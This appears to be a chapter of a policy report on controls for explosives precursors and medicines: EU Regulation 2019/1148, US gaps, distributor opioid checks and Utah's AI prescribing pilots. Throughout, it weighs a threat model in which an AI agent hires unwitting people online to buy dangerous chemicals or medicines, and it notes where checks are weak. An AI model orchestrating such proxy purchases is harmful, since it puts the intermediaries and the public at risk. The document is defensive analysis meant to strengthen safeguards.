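*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* requires a check on each buyer before the sale of the most dangerous explosives precursors. It bars the general public from buying them, lets member states license exceptions, and requires sellers to report suspicious orders. It has applied since 1 February 2021.

The new law replaced a similar one from 2013, which had helped to reduce the threat but, according to the new law's preamble, had not done enough to keep precursors away from criminals. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) names five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used homemade explosives. The attacks, in Paris, Brussels, Lyon, Manchester and London (at Parsons Green), all took place under the older rules.

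### From the order to the sale

The Regulation has two lists of chemicals. The public may not buy chemicals on the restricted list above a certain strength, but anyone may buy those on the reportable list. Sellers must watch for and report suspicious orders of reportable chemicals, and of restricted chemicals at any strength.

A customer counts as a member of the public if the purchase is unrelated to their trade, business or profession. A farmer who needs a restricted product for the farm is therefore a professional user, but the same farmer buying it for a hobby counts as a member of the public.

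| Purchase | What the seller must do | Effect on a hired buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted product, private customer without a licence | Refuse | Blocks the sale, whatever the buyer believes |
| Restricted product, private customer with a licence | Check identity and licence every time, and write the amount on the licence | Blocks the sale unless the buyer holds a licence |
| Restricted product, professional customer | Check identity, business details and intended use | Blocks most people with no relevant business |
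| Reportable product, any customer | Watch for suspicious signs and report them | Depends on the seller's judgement |

The ban also covers giving a restricted product away, bringing it into an EU country, possessing it and using it. A private person who collected such a product for an AI agent and handed it to someone else would break the law even if no money changed hands. That gives police a reason to intervene before anyone builds a bomb, but it won't deter an intermediary who has never heard of the rule.

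An applicant for a licence must show a real need for the product and a legitimate use. Officials also consider whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant would store the chemical, and any criminal convictions elsewhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts three years at most, and officials can suspend or revoke it. The law allows no licences for some chemicals, because private people have no good reason to want them.

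Few people would go through the licensing process for a small errand fee, and an unwitting applicant would have to explain to an official why they needed the chemical. The process therefore gives the authorities time and information that a shop assistant lacks.

Most countries do not offer the public a licence for restricted explosives precursors. The European Commission's list of national measures, which covers the 27 member states and Norway, describes a ban on public access in 17 countries and a licensing system in eight. It does not make the position clear for the other three. Even a licensing system can be narrow, as in Portugal, where it covers a single substance.

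Professional customers must identify themselves, give their company's details and state what the product is for. The seller must then judge whether that use fits the business. The seller can skip these questions for a customer who answered them within the past year if the new order is much like earlier ones. Sellers must keep the information for 18 months, because a bomb-maker may wait a long time before using what they bought.

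The law includes a model statement for professional customers, which countries can choose to use. By signing it, the customer promises to use the product only as declared and to pass it on only to someone who makes a similar declaration. A dishonest buyer can sign it anyway, but an employee misled by an AI agent might read the promise and realise they don't know who will end up with the product.

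### What sellers look for

A transaction is suspicious if the seller has reasonable grounds to think the chemical is for making explosives. The European Union gives sellers five signs to consider: the customer seems unclear about the intended use, cannot explain it plausibly, wants an unusual amount or combination of chemicals, refuses to show identification, or insists on an unusual form of payment.

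The last two signs fit a buyer with something to hide, but the first two could also apply to an unwitting intermediary. Someone running an errand for a stranger may not know what the product does, and the EU treats that ignorance as a reason for suspicion even if the customer is honest.

An agent could give its intermediary an explanation to repeat, so asking about the intended use works best when the seller knows enough to ask follow-up questions. The Regulation requires sellers to train their staff, and member states must run awareness campaigns at least once a year. When an order is automated, the seller has no conversation with the buyer to judge.

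Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, even if the customer gave up or the seller refused the sale. Each country must have a contact point that takes reports at any hour. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and disappearances within 24 hours of discovering them.

Sellers "may" refuse a suspicious transaction but don't have to, so a shop could comply by selling a reportable product to a worrying customer and calling the police the next morning. Selling first and reporting later can help investigators, as American officers found with cold medicines, but an explosives plot may need only one purchase. Lawmakers should require sellers to hold a suspicious order until the police reply.

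### Websites that connect buyers and sellers

Online shops have the same duties as physical ones. If a country allows licences, the shop must verify the customer's identity and licence. It can do this by, for example, having the courier inspect the licence on delivery, which gives a second person the chance to stop the sale.

Online marketplaces have lighter duties because they host other companies' sales. They do not have to check customers' licences, but they must tell sellers about the rules and help them comply. They must also have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and report any they find. The law does not require them to monitor everything on their sites or make them liable for missing a suspicious transaction if their procedures were adequate.

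A marketplace may know more about a customer's purchases than any of its sellers does. A customer could split a purchase into small orders from several shops. Each order would look normal to the shop that receives it, but the marketplace has a record of all of them.

RentAHuman and similar sites probably fall outside these duties, because the Regulation defines an online marketplace by the sale of precursors and a hiring site arranges the labour of the person who buys them. The hiring site may be the only company that can see that the buyer is working for someone else. The EU could require hiring platforms to report tasks that involve buying or moving a listed chemical. Such tasks should be rare, so the burden would be small.

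### Why rare plots produce so many false alarms

Almost everyone who buys an explosives precursor has an innocent reason, so even an accurate check will flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose people make 10 million purchases a year and 10 are malicious. A check catches 80 per cent of the malicious purchases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate ones. Now suppose licensing cuts purchases to 100,000 a year but stops none of the 10 malicious ones.

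| Invented example | Open market | Licensed market |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious purchases | 10 | 10 |
| True alarms | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | About 1 in 1,250 | About 1 in 14 |
| Malicious purchases missed | 2 | 2 |

The share of alarms that are true follows from Bayes' rule:

P(malicious | alarm) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

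Here s is the share of malicious purchases that the check catches, f is the share of legitimate purchases that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all purchases that are malicious. Licensing makes b a hundred times larger without changing s or f. To get the same improvement in the open market, the check would have to wrongly flag about one legitimate purchase in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, and a shop assistant is unlikely to be that accurate.

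The police may be able to handle 10,000 false alarms, since six or seven full-time officers could resolve them all if each took an hour. But an hour may be enough only to confirm that the customer is a real person with a clean record and a plausible story, and an unwitting intermediary would also fit that description. Finding out who asked for the product would take a longer visit, which police could make for 100 alarms much more easily than for 10,000.

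Sellers may find it harder to stay alert. If 10,000 shops shared the open market equally, each would raise about one false alarm a year and a true one about every 1,250 years. Staff who never see a report lead to anything may reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless. Police could help by telling sellers, at least in general terms, what became of their reports.

False alarms can also harm customers' privacy, because a report can give the police an innocent person's name and details of what they bought. The Regulation requires sellers and authorities to follow EU data protection law when they handle this information.

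The example leaves out one benefit of licensing and one drawback. Some of the 10 plotters would fail to get a licence or not dare to apply, so there would be fewer malicious purchases. But those who did get one would look unusually respectable, so sellers would probably catch fewer than 80 per cent of them. Both effects would reduce the number of true alarms, so sellers could appear to be catching almost nobody even if the licensing system worked well.

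### An overdue evaluation

The European Union required the European Commission to evaluate the Regulation and report by 2 February 2026. A public consultation ran from March to June 2025, and that November the Commission said the evaluation was still under way. In a February 2026 counter-terrorism plan, the Commission wrote that it was reviewing the law and that terrorists still showed interest in homemade explosives. A limited search found no published evaluation.

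National figures are also hard to find. Since 2022 every member state has had to send the Commission yearly totals for suspicious transactions, thefts, licence applications, licences issued and inspections, along with the most common reasons for refusing a licence. But the Regulation does not require anyone to publish them, and the same search found no EU-wide totals for reports, licences or prosecutions. The Commission could publish these totals without revealing anything useful to someone planning an attack.

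The total number of reports would be hard to interpret on its own. If reports doubled, the cause could be more plots, or sellers becoming more alert or more nervous. It would help to know how many reports led to an investigation and how many of those investigations uncovered a plot.

Some governments were slow to complete their own rules. An EU regulation applies directly, but each country must set the penalties and appoint inspectors. Ireland's *European Union (Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors) Regulations 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026) took effect in March 2026, five years after the EU law began to apply. The EU law also covers Northern Ireland, where the Northern Ireland Office (2025) was still consulting on the changes needed to implement it fully. According to *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, those changes took effect in June 2026, although the region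 has had its own controls since the 1970s.

The Commission can add chemicals to the reportable list, and in an emergency it can do so immediately. It did not use this power between July 2019 and October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023). It considered some new substances and decided that none needed listing. The list may have been adequate, but the same document describes the threat as high and evolving, and people evading drug controls are known to switch to unlisted chemicals. Member states can also restrict a chemical themselves if they have reasonable grounds and inform the Commission and the other member states.

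By 2025 the European Commission was paying more attention to gaps in the rules. In a consultation described in its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, it asked how serious the threat from alternative precursors was and how to control them. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian summary of the planned revision, reports that the new rules may also cover other high-risk chemicals that people could use in attacks. That would matter for harm carried out by AI agents through people, because a person with a private grudge may have no interest in explosives. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the Commission promised a legislative proposal in 2026.

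### Have the rules prevented attacks?

The Commission's list of attacks with homemade explosives ends in 2019, before the current rules applied. The lack of later attacks on the list is only weak evidence that the rules work, because the list gives examples and may be incomplete. Two of the five attacks were also in Britain, which left the EU in 2020, so a British attack today would no longer appear in EU statistics.

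Much else changed at about the same time. Islamic State, the group behind the Paris and Brussels attacks, lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019. The pandemic then closed many of the crowded places that terrorists attack. The Commission notes that terrorists have turned to simple methods such as knives and vehicles, which need no precursors. Controls on chemicals may have encouraged that change, but such attacks are also easier to organise than bombings.

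Even without these complications, attacks are too rare for a simple comparison. If they happen independently, at an average of λ per period, the chance of seeing exactly k in one period is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a region expects four attacks in five years. If a new law has no effect, there is still a 24 per cent chance of two attacks or fewer, which would look like a fall of at least half. If the law halves the risk, there is a 14 per cent chance of four attacks or more, which would make the law look like a failure. A government could easily draw the wrong conclusion from five years of data.

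The state-by-state comparisons that worked for methamphetamine would not help much with the EU's rules, because they took effect in every member state on the same day. Researchers could compare countries that ban public access with countries that license it, but there would still be too few attacks for a useful comparison.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. A person who gives up after reading that they need a licence leaves no record, and neither does an agent that drops a plan after finding that private customers cannot buy the product. A seller who refuses a sale may report it, but nobody can be sure what the customer would have done with the product.

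Researchers can measure the individual steps instead. Inspectors could send trained test customers to shops and websites and count how often the seller asks for a licence, refuses or files a report. Some could play an unwitting intermediary who has real identification but only a vague idea of what the product is for. The results would replace the invented 80 per cent with a measured figure, though they would not show how many attacks the rules prevent.

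For now, the case for the Regulation rests mainly on how it works. It forces most private buyers of restricted products to find another source, which takes time and may bring them into contact with people who could report them. That should hinder a lone plotter or a hired stranger more than an organised group, though the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

### The gap in the United States

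The United States regulates finished explosives strictly but has no federal system like the EU's for ordinary retail sales of their precursors. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, found in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018) that federal controls concentrated on earlier parts of the supply chain, such as factories and transport, and left retail sales largely uncovered.

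The study compared several ways to fill the gap: banning sales to private customers, licensing those customers, recording their purchases, or expanding voluntary training and reporting. It did not choose one, but recommended that the Department of Homeland Security analyse the costs and benefits in more detail and that voluntary measures get more support in the meantime. This caution was reasonable, because a ban would affect many legitimate users and nobody could say how many attacks it would prevent. But attacks are too rare ever to resolve that uncertainty, so the same reasoning would justify waiting indefinitely.

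Congress had already told the department in 2007 to register the people who bought and sold one precursor. The department proposed rules in 2011, but more than a decade later it had not brought them into force.

Congress let the main US federal programme for chemical security, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, expire on 28 July 2023 and had not restored it two years later. The programme required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect their chemicals against theft and attack, and let the government check workers' names against a terrorism database. The government can still offer advice, but it can no longer use the programme to inspect sites or make their owners fix problems.

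The lapse made theft from large sites easier to attempt, but it did not change what a customer could buy in a shop, because the programme had never covered retail customers. Renewing the programme would therefore do little about proxy purchases. American shops rely mainly on voluntary schemes in which officials teach staff what to look for. A trained seller can be as observant as a European one, but an untrained seller has no duty to ask questions, and a customer who dislikes being questioned can try another shop.

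### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism. In June federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with providing material support. They alleged that he shared Bartkus's extreme views against human reproduction and supplied him with an explosives precursor. Park died in custody that month, so no court tested the allegations.

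According to the criminal complaint, Park shipped a precursor to Bartkus in January 2025 and paid for another delivery shortly before the attack. If so, this was a proxy purchase, and the seller of the January precursor would have had no reason to know that Bartkus existed. Park was allegedly a willing partner, but the purchase would have looked much the same to a seller if Park had been an unwitting worker hired online.

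The Justice Department's public account of the charge does not mention any seller who questioned, refused or reported a purchase, though one may have done so. Federal law did not require the sort of check that the EU demands, so a sale without any questions could have been legal. Under the EU's rules, a private customer would probably have been unable to buy the product. Park could have tried another source, but he would have had to lie about his profession or find someone willing to break the law.

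Investigators also found that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosives a few days before Park came to stay with him. They treated the records as evidence of his plans, much like a search history. They did not allege that the chatbot suggested the attack, chose the target, recruited Park or ordered anything. The case is therefore one in which a person who already had a violent aim used software to pursue it.

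The chatbot's provider could see what Bartkus was asking about and the seller could see what Park was buying, but neither could see both. A report from either company might have led police to the other if someone had followed it up before May. In the United States, neither company had a clear legal duty to make a report.

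## Prescription medicines, from distributor checks to AI prescribers

The government restricts controlled medicines, such as opioids, because people may misuse them or become dependent on them. Since 1971, American companies that distribute these medicines have had a legal duty to report suspicious orders, a duty that sellers of explosives precursors in the United States generally do not have. Several companies and professionals handle a controlled medicine before it reaches the patient, and each has something to check.

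Most other prescription medicines have fewer safeguards, mainly the prescriber and the pharmacist. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether AI can do part of the prescriber's job.

### From the factory to the patient

| Stage | Check on a controlled medicine | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The DEA sets yearly production quotas for the most restricted medicines | Nothing about individual buyers |
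| Distributor | Monitors pharmacies' orders and reports suspicious ones | A pharmacy that orders far more than its patients should need |
| Prescriber | Decides whether the patient has a medical need | Symptoms or a story that do not fit |
| Prescription database | Lists the controlled medicines a patient has already received | A patient who gets the same drug from several doctors |
| Pharmacist | Must refuse a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose | A forged or implausible prescription |

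Quotas and distributor checks apply to bulk supply, so a human intermediary seeking a single packet for an AI agent would mainly have to get past the prescriber and the pharmacist.

### Why distributors missed the opioid crisis

The rules required distributors to look for orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that departed from a pharmacy's normal pattern. Manufacturers and distributors also had to report their opioid shipments to the DEA, so the agency had a record of how many pills each pharmacy received. After a court released part of that record in 2019, the Washington Post counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012.

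The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in 2018 that over about a decade, distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of around 3,000 people. That is nearly 7,000 pills per resident. Many customers came from elsewhere, but travelling a long way to a small-town pharmacy for opioids was also a warning sign.

Each distributor could see only its own sales, so a pharmacy that bought from several looked less unusual to each. Distributors also earned money from the orders they were supposed to question. The DEA had the combined figures but did little with them while the pills were still being shipped. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because most companies reported to local offices.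 The DEA also raised the production quota for oxycodone by about 400 per cent between 2002 and 2013, which weakened the first check in the supply chain.

The distributors mainly argued that they had delivered what pharmacies ordered to fill doctors' prescriptions. A federal judge in West Virginia accepted this in 2022, but an appeals court revived the case in 2025. The argument has some force, because much of the growth in opioid use came from doctors who sincerely believed they were treating pain. But accepting it would make the distributor's check pointless, since that check is meant to catch what earlier checks missed.

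Distributors also used to report some suspicious orders and ship them anyway. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's position that a distributor must hold a suspicious order unless it investigates and resolves the suspicion. The EU has no such requirement for explosives precursors.

### What the settlements changed

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, the three largest American distributors, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years in a settlement that became final in 2022, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to stop shipping suspicious orders, keep sales staff out of decisions about those orders, and fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. A 2018 law had already required the DEA to tell distributors how much opioid medicine a pharmacy was getting from all its suppliers. The clearinghouse and the law both address the main weakness,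 which was that no company could see a pharmacy's total supply.

The stricter checks also affected legitimate patients. The New York Times reported in 2023 that distributors had cut off or limited supplies to some pharmacies, which then could not fill prescriptions for medicines such as those for attention deficit disorder. Pharmacists complained that distributors would not tell them what the limits were. Keeping the limits secret makes them harder to evade, but honest pharmacists then cannot plan for them or explain the problem to patients.

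By the time the settlement took effect, illicit fentanyl was causing most American overdose deaths, and pharmacy distributors had no control over its supply. This makes it hard to tell how many deaths the new checks have prevented.

### Prescription databases

All American states now have an electronic database, called a prescription drug monitoring programme, that records controlled medicines as pharmacies dispense them. Doctors can check a patient's record before prescribing, and many states require them to. The databases were designed partly to stop people from getting the same medicine from several doctors who don't know about each other.

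*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug–Related Outcomes in the United States* (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 29 studies of state prescription databases. Eleven of the 16 studies on prescribing found that it fell after a state introduced a database, and all three on diversion and supply found reductions. Four of the eight studies on deaths found a fall. Databases tended to work better when doctors had to consult them.

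An earlier review, *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* (Fink, Schleimer and colleagues, 2018), found only weak evidence linking the programs to fewer fatal overdoses. It also found that heroin overdoses rose in three of the six studies that measured them. Some patients who lost access to prescribed opioids may have turned to illegal ones, which are more dangerous because the buyer cannot know the dose. But heroin was spreading at the same time for other reasons, so the programs may not have caused the increase.

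Counting studies this way is crude because it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and many of the studies analysed the same states. The reviews still support a fairly clear conclusion about prescribing and a much less certain one about deaths. A state that restricts prescriptions should also treat people who are already dependent, or it may push some of them towards illegal suppliers.

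Like the electronic logs for cold medicines, these databases are little help against a single request. They also mainly cover controlled medicines. Medicines that aren't addictive can also be dangerous to the wrong person, and for many of them the doctor has no equivalent warning system.

### Illegal online pharmacies

Some websites sell prescription medicines without a valid prescription, which removes both the prescriber and any honest pharmacist as checks on the sale. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents the bodies that license American pharmacies, has found that about 95 per cent of the online sellers it reviews break the law or fail its safety standards. This is a share of websites rather than sales, and one large legitimate pharmacy can serve more patients than thousands of illegal sites. Some of the violations are licensing failures.

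Interpol reported in June 2025 that a six-month enforcement operation in 90 countries had led to 769 arrests and the seizure of 50.4 million doses. The authorities also shut down about 13,000 websites, social media pages, channels and bots. These figures don't measure how much of the trade remained, and a seller can replace a website much faster than investigators can build a case.

Payment companies may be a better chokepoint. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues bought goods advertised through spam and traced how the sellers operated. A few banks processed the payments for 95 per cent of the advertised medicines, software and imitation luxury goods. Sellers can replace a web address in minutes, but replacing a bank takes longer. Cryptocurrency has probably weakened this chokepoint since then, though many customers still prefer to pay by card.

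Illegal sellers also endanger their own customers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged 18 people over fake online pharmacies that allegedly sold counterfeit pills containing fentanyl. They linked the scheme to at least nine deaths. An intermediary who orders from such a site on an AI agent's instructions could be harmed even if the agent's plan was aimed at someone else.

Legal telehealth can also fail as a check. US law has generally required an in-person examination before a doctor prescribes controlled medicines online, but the government relaxed this rule during the Covid pandemic and has repeatedly extended the exception. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, a telehealth company, over a scheme to supply stimulants to people without a legitimate need. Licensed clinicians had signed those prescriptions, so a human signature does not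 guarantee that anyone exercised judgement.

### AI prescribers in Utah

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for people in Utah. Prescribing normally requires a medical licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other regulators to suspend a rule for one company while officials study the results. The suspension can last up to a year, with possible extensions. These agreements cannot waive federal law, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

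Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, describes how the AI renews prescriptions. The patient verifies their identity and provides evidence of an existing prescription, which the system compares with a national record of prescriptions. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

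Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, mostly for long-term conditions. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Doctors and pharmacists who reviewed the list for the state had several riskier medicines removed before the launch, and the state has since removed two more. In May 2026 the office also proposed extra screening questions and compulsory doctor's visits for several higher-risk medicines still on the list.

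Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have similar agreements for prescription renewals. The shortest of the three companies' lists has about 20 medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer questions about their health, and the system recommends a treatment. It can prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

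### The stages of physician review

Both companies start with doctors checking every prescription and can move to lighter supervision if the AI performs well.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients in the original agreement; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
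| Review of every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to about the 500th patient |
| Review of a sample | 5 to 10 per cent each month | At least 10 per cent |

Accounts of the later stages of Nolla's pilot differ. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the second stage covers about 500 patients, after the first 100. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) says the second stage ends at the 500th patient and is followed by weekly samples. The state's answers describe weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third.

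The state also requires two physicians to approve each prescription in Nolla's first stage. To move on, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95 per cent of the time and must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. A serious injury or system failure would send every case back to human review.

Doctronic's change from 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group of medicines was a clear improvement. Under the original rule, a system that had renewed mostly blood pressure tablets could have qualified to renew antidepressants without prior review. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to move to full automation soon.

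Early results for ordinary patients were reassuring. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the AI tended to be too cautious. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

Those results reveal little about people who seek medicine in order to hurt someone. If a share p of requests is malicious, the chance of seeing at least one among n requests is:

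P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one request in 10,000 were malicious (an illustrative figure), there would be a 1 per cent chance that Nolla's first 100 patients included such a request, and a 2.5 per cent chance for a group of 250. The state would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance that at least one was malicious. An AI could therefore pass every stage without anyone learning how it responds to a malicious patient.

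Reviewing a sample of prescriptions later would not help much either. A reviewer who checks 10 per cent of prescriptions will see about one malicious request in ten and may not recognise it, and the pharmacy may already have supplied the medicine by then.

Deliberate testing is a better way to learn about rare behaviour. An outside security test of Doctronic found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials responded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the supply of controlled substances. Neither point addresses someone who seeks a non-controlled medicine for a harmful purpose. Utah now has independent auditors examine the systems' safeguards. It could also require a company to pass a test in which trained people pose as dishonest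 or misled patients before human review is reduced.

### Judging the person who asks

A doctor talking to a patient can notice if the patient seems frightened, is reading from notes or doesn't know what their medicine is for. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a text conversation with an AI cannot directly replace a clinician's observation of a patient's demeanour. A full medical record may contain a doctor's note about suspected diversion, which a list of dispensed medicines would not. The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their records.

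The main safeguard in a renewal is the earlier prescription. A human clinician has already decided that this patient needs this medicine, so an intermediary who has never had the prescription cannot qualify. This is a strong barrier against an AI agent that hires a stranger at random. It is weaker when the agent has paid or persuaded a genuine patient to hand over their medicine, because the patient's identity, prescription and symptoms would all be real. A human doctor could miss this too, but might notice during a conversation that something has changed.

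Nolla's patients need no earlier prescription, so its safety depends much more on which drugs the AI can prescribe. Acne creams can irritate the skin or harm a pregnancy, but they are not much use for hurting someone else, so the AI does not need to be good at judging patients' intentions.

This protection would weaken if the list grew. Fadul told KSL that AI prescribing also shows promise for urinary tract infections and influenza, and that he would like the acne programme to accept patients from age 13. Neither change would pose much risk of diversion, but each expansion makes the next one easier to propose. The state excludes controlled substances from every prescribing pilot, which addresses addiction and resale. It should also assess whether a patient's supply of each medicine could seriously harm someone else, and keep human review for those that could.

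When an AI issues a prescription, the pharmacist may be the last person who can object. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that an AI issued the renewal and give them a direct way to refer it to a Doctronic physician. A local pharmacist may know the patient and their usual medicines. But pharmacists are busy, and a prescription that has passed several automated checks may look safer than it is. Nolla can also send prescriptions directly to patients, who may choose a pharmacy where nobody knows them.

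### The dispute with the medical board

In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or stopped benefiting from the treatment. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was running.

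State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answered the board's concern about the first stage but not about the later stages, when the AI would issue renewals before anyone reviewed them. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the office.

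The state's better argument is that the board was comparing AI with an ideal doctor. The May memorandum describes clinicians approving queues of renewals with little individual review, telehealth doctors renewing prescriptions for people they have never met, and pharmacists in most states supplying emergency refills from dispensing records alone. If the existing check often consists of a few seconds spent on a list, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough. The main weakness in this comparison, which the office concedes, is that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may know them, so both have information that the AI lacks.

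### Access to medicine

Utah and the companies give good reasons for trying. According to Doctronic's proposal, there is a shortage of primary care doctors in all or part of every Utah county but five. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Patients can wait weeks for an appointment, while an AI can handle a renewal in minutes, at night and in several languages. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that people are unhappy with long waits and high prices. Fadul argues that dermatologists who spend less time on simple acne could spend more on melanoma.

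The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, because people also go without medicines when they can't afford them, forget to take them or dislike the side effects. After the first three months of Doctronic's pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, since it had planned to measure most outcomes later.

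The companies also have commercial reasons. Nolla charges $4.99 a month, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he envisions AI letting each doctor manage thousands more patients. That could make care cheaper, but it would leave each doctor less time to notice an unusual request.

For low-risk medicines, the benefits of access probably outweigh the added risk of diversion. Many more people need a routine renewal than would try to misuse one, and someone planning harm has little use for most of the medicines on these lists. But for a medicine that could seriously injure another person, the harm from one malicious request could outweigh the convenience of many honest ones.

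### Who answers for a mistake

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a physician's name, and companies must self-insure or buy malpractice cover. But Doctronic claimed in its original terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now forbids companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

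Utah is also preparing permanent rules, and on 24 November 2026 the AI office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft treats a system as autonomous if it diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A review counts only if a licensed clinician assesses "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor who approves a long list of renewals at once should therefore not count as a safeguard.

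The draft would also hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and expose it to malpractice claims. These rules matter more as the programme grows. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three new health pilots in October that could eventually operate without human review.

However, malpractice law mainly protects patients, and someone harmed by a diverted medicine may never have dealt with the company. Doctronic's agreement preserves the right of such third parties to sue, but they might still have to prove that the company could have foreseen the misuse. Utah could make this easier to prove by requiring companies to record and report requests that looked like attempts at diversion, including those the AI refused. The agreement currently requires monthly reports of how many renewals the AI accepted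 and denied, but not a separate count of suspected diversion.

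## Smaller medicine packs and pesticide bans

A prescription puts a clinician between the customer and a medicine, but anyone can buy a common painkiller without one. For products like this, a government can limit how much a shop sells at a time or take the product off the market. Public health researchers call both approaches means restriction, because they make it harder for people in crisis to get something they could use to harm themselves. (Anyone in crisis can call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or 988 in the United States.)

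### The 1998 limits on paracetamol packs

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a cheap painkiller that can damage the liver in overdose. In September 1998 the UK reduced the pack sizes that shops and pharmacies could sell, and applied the same limits to aspirin. Hospital patients had told researchers that their overdoses were often impulsive and involved medicine they already had at home. Officials hoped that smaller packs would reduce the amount people kept there.

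*UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) estimated that the law prevented 199 deaths in its first three years, 118 of them involving paracetamol and the rest aspirin and related drugs. Yearly admissions to liver units for paracetamol poisoning fell from 349 to 230, and transplants from 32 to about 21. Overdoses of a painkiller the law didn't cover rose by 27 per cent in the second and third years, so some people probably switched to it, but total poisoning deaths still fell.

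The number of paracetamol tablets sold in the UK rose from about 520 million in 1996–97 to 580 million in 2001–02, so the law did not make the drug scarce. Pack limits seem to have worked by limiting how much people had at hand in a crisis, whereas precursor controls reduced methamphetamine use only while they kept that drug in short supply.

### Separating the law from the trend

A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake a long-running trend for the effect of a law. An interrupted time-series study deals with this by fitting one line to the data before the law and another to the data after it:

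Y(t) = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × Law(t) + β3 × (time since the law) + ε(t)

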